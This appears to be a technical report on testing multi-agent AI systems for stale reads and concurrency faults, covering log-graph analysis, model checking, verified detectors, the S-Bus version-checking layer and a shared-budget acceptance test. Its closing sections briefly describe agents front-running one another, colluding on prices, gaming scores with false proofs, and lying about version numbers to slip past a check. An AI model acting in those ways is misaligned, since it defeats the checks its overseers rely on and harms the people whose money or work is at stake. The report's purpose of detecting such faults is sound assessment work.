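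Their example is a payroll program with two functions. One adds an employee, and the other raises everyone's salary by 1,000 and then, in a separate transaction, counts the employees and adds 1,000 for each to the recorded salary total. If there are two employees and someone adds a third between the raise and the count, the total goes up by 3,000 even though only two people got the raise. A log of the two functions running one after the other doesn't show this error, but it contains enough information to infer it.

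2AD turns the log into a graph. Each operation is a point, and a line joins two operations if they use the same data and at least one of them writes to it. 2AD then looks for a path that leaves a request at one operation and returns to it at another. In the payroll program, the path goes from the raise to the new employee and back to the count. A request can also form such a loop with a copy of itself, which is how two identical withdrawals can overdraw an account.

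Warszawski and Bailis prove that these loops reveal every possible anomaly among the logged requests. Some loops are false alarms because the database or the application prevents the ordering they represent. A further step removes the loops that the database's isolation level rules out.

The tool took less than ten seconds per shop but returned a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations. Keeping only the pairs that involved important data, such as the number of times a voucher had been used, cut the median to 37. For each attack that worked on a test shop, the researchers checked that the same result could not occur when the requests ran one at a time. Four of the reported vulnerabilities could not be exploited because the application used its own lock or rechecked the data.

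To apply 2AD to agents, the assessor needs a log that records which agent and task each operation belongs to. The assessor should treat the whole task as one request, because an agent carries values from one tool call to the next in its context. In two of the shops, order totals similarly came from the customer's request instead of the database. That fault was outside 2AD's scope, and the tool flagged it only because checkout also read other data. 2AD can't find faults in requests that are missing from the log, and agents may choose different tools each time, so one run is unlikely to be enough.

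### Model checking and verified detectors

A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. Khan used one called TLC on a model in which agents read shared values, generate a response and then write. With two agents and one shared item, TLC found a stale generation within five states.

A fault in a small model also exists in a larger one, because the extra agents can stay idle, but finding no fault in a small model doesn't show that a larger one has none. For one design, TLC checked all 9.3 million states with two agents and three operations and found no violation. With three agents and up to nine operations, it explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes and found none, but it hadn't finished, so a violation remains possible.

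Khan also wrote detectors that search the log of a finished run for four of the anomalies. Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs, to prove that the detectors are sound (they flag only what meets the anomaly's definition) and complete (they flag everything that meets it). Both properties hold only for what the log contains, so a detector will miss a stale read that is missing from the log.

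Because ordinary logs often don't show which results an agent later withdrew, the detector for causal cascades looks for a broader pattern than the anomaly itself. It flags every read of a value that no surviving write in the log produced, and only those reads. Some of them are harmless reads of starting values, and logging those values as writes removes the false alarms.

Khan's proofs about systems that prevent anomalies also rely on the proof checker and its standard library, two axioms about how the code represents text and missing values, and three unproved statements about the lock that stops threads from interfering with each other. Khan lists these assumptions.

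The model also assumes deterministic generation, meaning that an agent given the same inputs always produces the same output, but the outputs of real language models vary. Khan notes that the proofs about recorded runs don't need this assumption, because a log either contains a stale generation or it doesn't. However, Khan's reruns with old and new values showed that a flagged read may not have affected the agent's decision.

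A clean run also does not guarantee that the next one will be clean. At the 35% rate of stale generation in Khan's support pipeline, a one-session test would pass 65% of the time, but all ten sessions of a longer test would be clean only 1.3% of the time.

An assessor needs repeated runs to estimate the rate for a given setup. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 independent runs put the estimate within ten percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% confidence. Khan leaves a machine-checked version of such a bound as an open problem because Verus lacks the necessary probability theory, but an assessor can use the inequality without a machine-checked proof.

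### Comparing a run with every serial order

The most direct test is to give agents conflicting tasks and compare the outcome with what they would have produced working one at a time. Two agents can work in only two possible orders, but ten can work in about 3.6 million, so small groups are easier to test. An exact comparison would also fail over harmless differences in wording. For each pair of tasks, Lyu and colleagues instead wrote conditions that a result from either order would meet. In the Kubernetes case, the canary had to end up fully configured and on the correct image.

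Even if all ten of their runs for a pair and method were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Pausing one agent after it reads until another has written forces the conflict, so each run gives more information.

Lyu and colleagues' definition of serializability covers the final state and also requires each agent to have seen what it would have seen at its place in the order. The comparison should therefore include messages and other outside effects, because an agent could email a customer an outdated figure and still leave every record correct.

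### What *S-Bus* could observe

*S-Bus*, also by Khan, shows how much a test result depends on what the system can record. The system sits between agents and their shared data and logs the version of each item an agent fetches. When the agent tries to write, the system compares the logged versions with the current ones and rejects the write if another item the agent read has changed. It separately checks the version of the item being written.

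Tests of this system, PostgreSQL and Redis produced no structural corruptions in 884,110 write attempts. A structural corruption here is a write that the system accepted even though its own records showed that the agent had used an outdated version. In 200,880 of the attempts, each agent wrote only to its own item and no conflict occurred, so these attempts are weak evidence that the checks work. The three systems caught all 427,308 conflicts in the other attempts, which is stronger evidence and puts the miss rate below about 7 in a million at 95% confidence. In a smaller test with the version check turned off, the corruption rate was 97.5%, which shows that the test can detect corruptions.

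On one coding workload, the log captured 26.1% of reads, counting only items that agents fetched at the same step where they used them. The rest were mostly items that agents remembered from earlier. The 26.1% figure understates the protection, because if an agent fetches an item at step 5 and uses it again at step 12, the system can still check the version from step 5. When earlier fetches were also counted, the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used.

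Agents are poor judges of what they used, however. In a sample from another workload, an AI judge found that 32% of the items agents claimed to have relied on had played no part in their work. A human annotator put the figure at 49%. These figures don't support the conclusion in *S-Bus* that the log's true coverage must be below 70%. Only 0.2 of every 100 claimed items are missing from the log, so even if 49 are irrelevant, the log still contains almost all of the other 51. Coverage would be lower if agents had also relied on items they didn't mention, but these figures don't measure that.

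The judges also disagreed with each other, so any estimate of what agents relied on is rough. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.46. The main AI judge and the human scored 0.69 over all 400 cases, and 0.93 over the 93 cases where both gave a clear yes or no.

The system also relies on agents to report real version numbers. Its record of no corruptions doesn't show whether it would stop an agent that lies about a version number to get an outdated write accepted.

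### A clean log and a correct result

A structurally clean log shows that the system followed its rules about versions, but not that the resulting document, plan or program makes sense. In one *S-Bus* experiment, four agents wrote to the same item, such as an investment plan. With the checks on, the result contradicted itself in all 90 trials, compared with 77 of 90 (86%) with the checks off. The checks made agents retry until more of their changes survived, including contradictory ones. For example, one agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%.

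In another experiment, groups with fully current information produced faulty work in 40.6% of runs, compared with 29.1% when one agent used an old copy. The proposed explanation is that the up-to-date agents all tried to fix the same problem. GPT-4o-mini judged the results of both experiments, and nobody has compared its judgments with those of people.

When each agent had its own item, the same model rated all 600 results coherent, both with and without the checks. Stale reads may have been harmless there, or the test may have been too easy to reveal any harm. An assessor needs a separate check of the outcome, such as running the finished program or reconciling accounts with a bank statement.

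The assessor should also check that agents can finish their work, since a system could keep its log free of inconsistencies by rejecting every write. When 16 agents wrote to one item, 85.6% of attempts failed. If attempts fail independently at that rate, an agent with five tries succeeds only 54% of the time, though *S-Bus* gives 47%.

### An acceptance test for a shared $100 budget

Suppose agents A and B share $100 and each wants to make a $60 payment. Each checks the balance and then pays. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both agents check before either pays, and an unprotected system makes both payments.

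The balance alone can hide this. If both agents read $100 and each writes back $40, the database shows $40, just as it would after either serial order, although $120 has left the account. The test therefore needs the payment service's own records. Once every request has settled, this must hold, with none of the three amounts below zero:

balance + money still reserved + money paid = $100

The following cases cover the main orderings and failures for a system that reserves money before paying:

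| Case | What the tester does | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In turn | Run A then B, and B then A, with $60 each | The first pays and the second gets a refusal |
| Both check first | Let both read $100, then let them reserve in either order | Only one pays |
| Both fit | Do the same with $60 and $40 | Both pay, if necessary after a retry |
| Lost reply | Complete A's payment but drop the reply, let A retry, then let B ask for $60 | A pays once and B gets a refusal |
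| Failed payment | Make A's payment fail after the reservation, then let B ask for $60 | B pays |
| Burst | Send 50 requests for $10 at once | Exactly ten go through |

The tester forces the second case by pausing A after its balance check until B has checked too. If checking and reserving happen in one transaction, the pause has to go inside that transaction, on a test copy of the database with the same isolation level as the live one. The database may make B wait for A, so the pause needs a time limit to keep the test from hanging. The tester should first run this case with the protection off. If the system doesn't overspend, the test isn't forcing the intended order.

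A pass covers only these routes to the money. Another program might access the account without making a reservation, or the database might behave differently while switching to a backup server. If the burst passes 300 times in a row, the failure rate at the test's timing is probably below 1%, but an attacker may find timing that fails more often. The test also doesn't show whether the money went to the right recipient or to the more important of the two bills.

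### Exploits that also work in turn

Consistency tests can't detect an exploit that also works when agents act one after another. Suppose A reads in a shared task list that B is about to spend $60, and quickly reserves the money for itself. The result is the same as if A had gone first, so the budget test passes even though A has front-run B.

Collusion and score gaming can also pass the test because neither depends on stale data or the order of events. Sellers can collude to keep prices high even with current data, and a false proof remains false regardless of the order in which events are processed. Detecting collusion requires a competitive price benchmark, and detecting score gaming requires hidden tests of accepted work.

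The budget test can still help find an incentive for front-running. The tester runs both serial orders and compares what each agent gains. If an agent gains more by going first and can influence the order, it has a reason to front-run even though the account can never be overdrawn.
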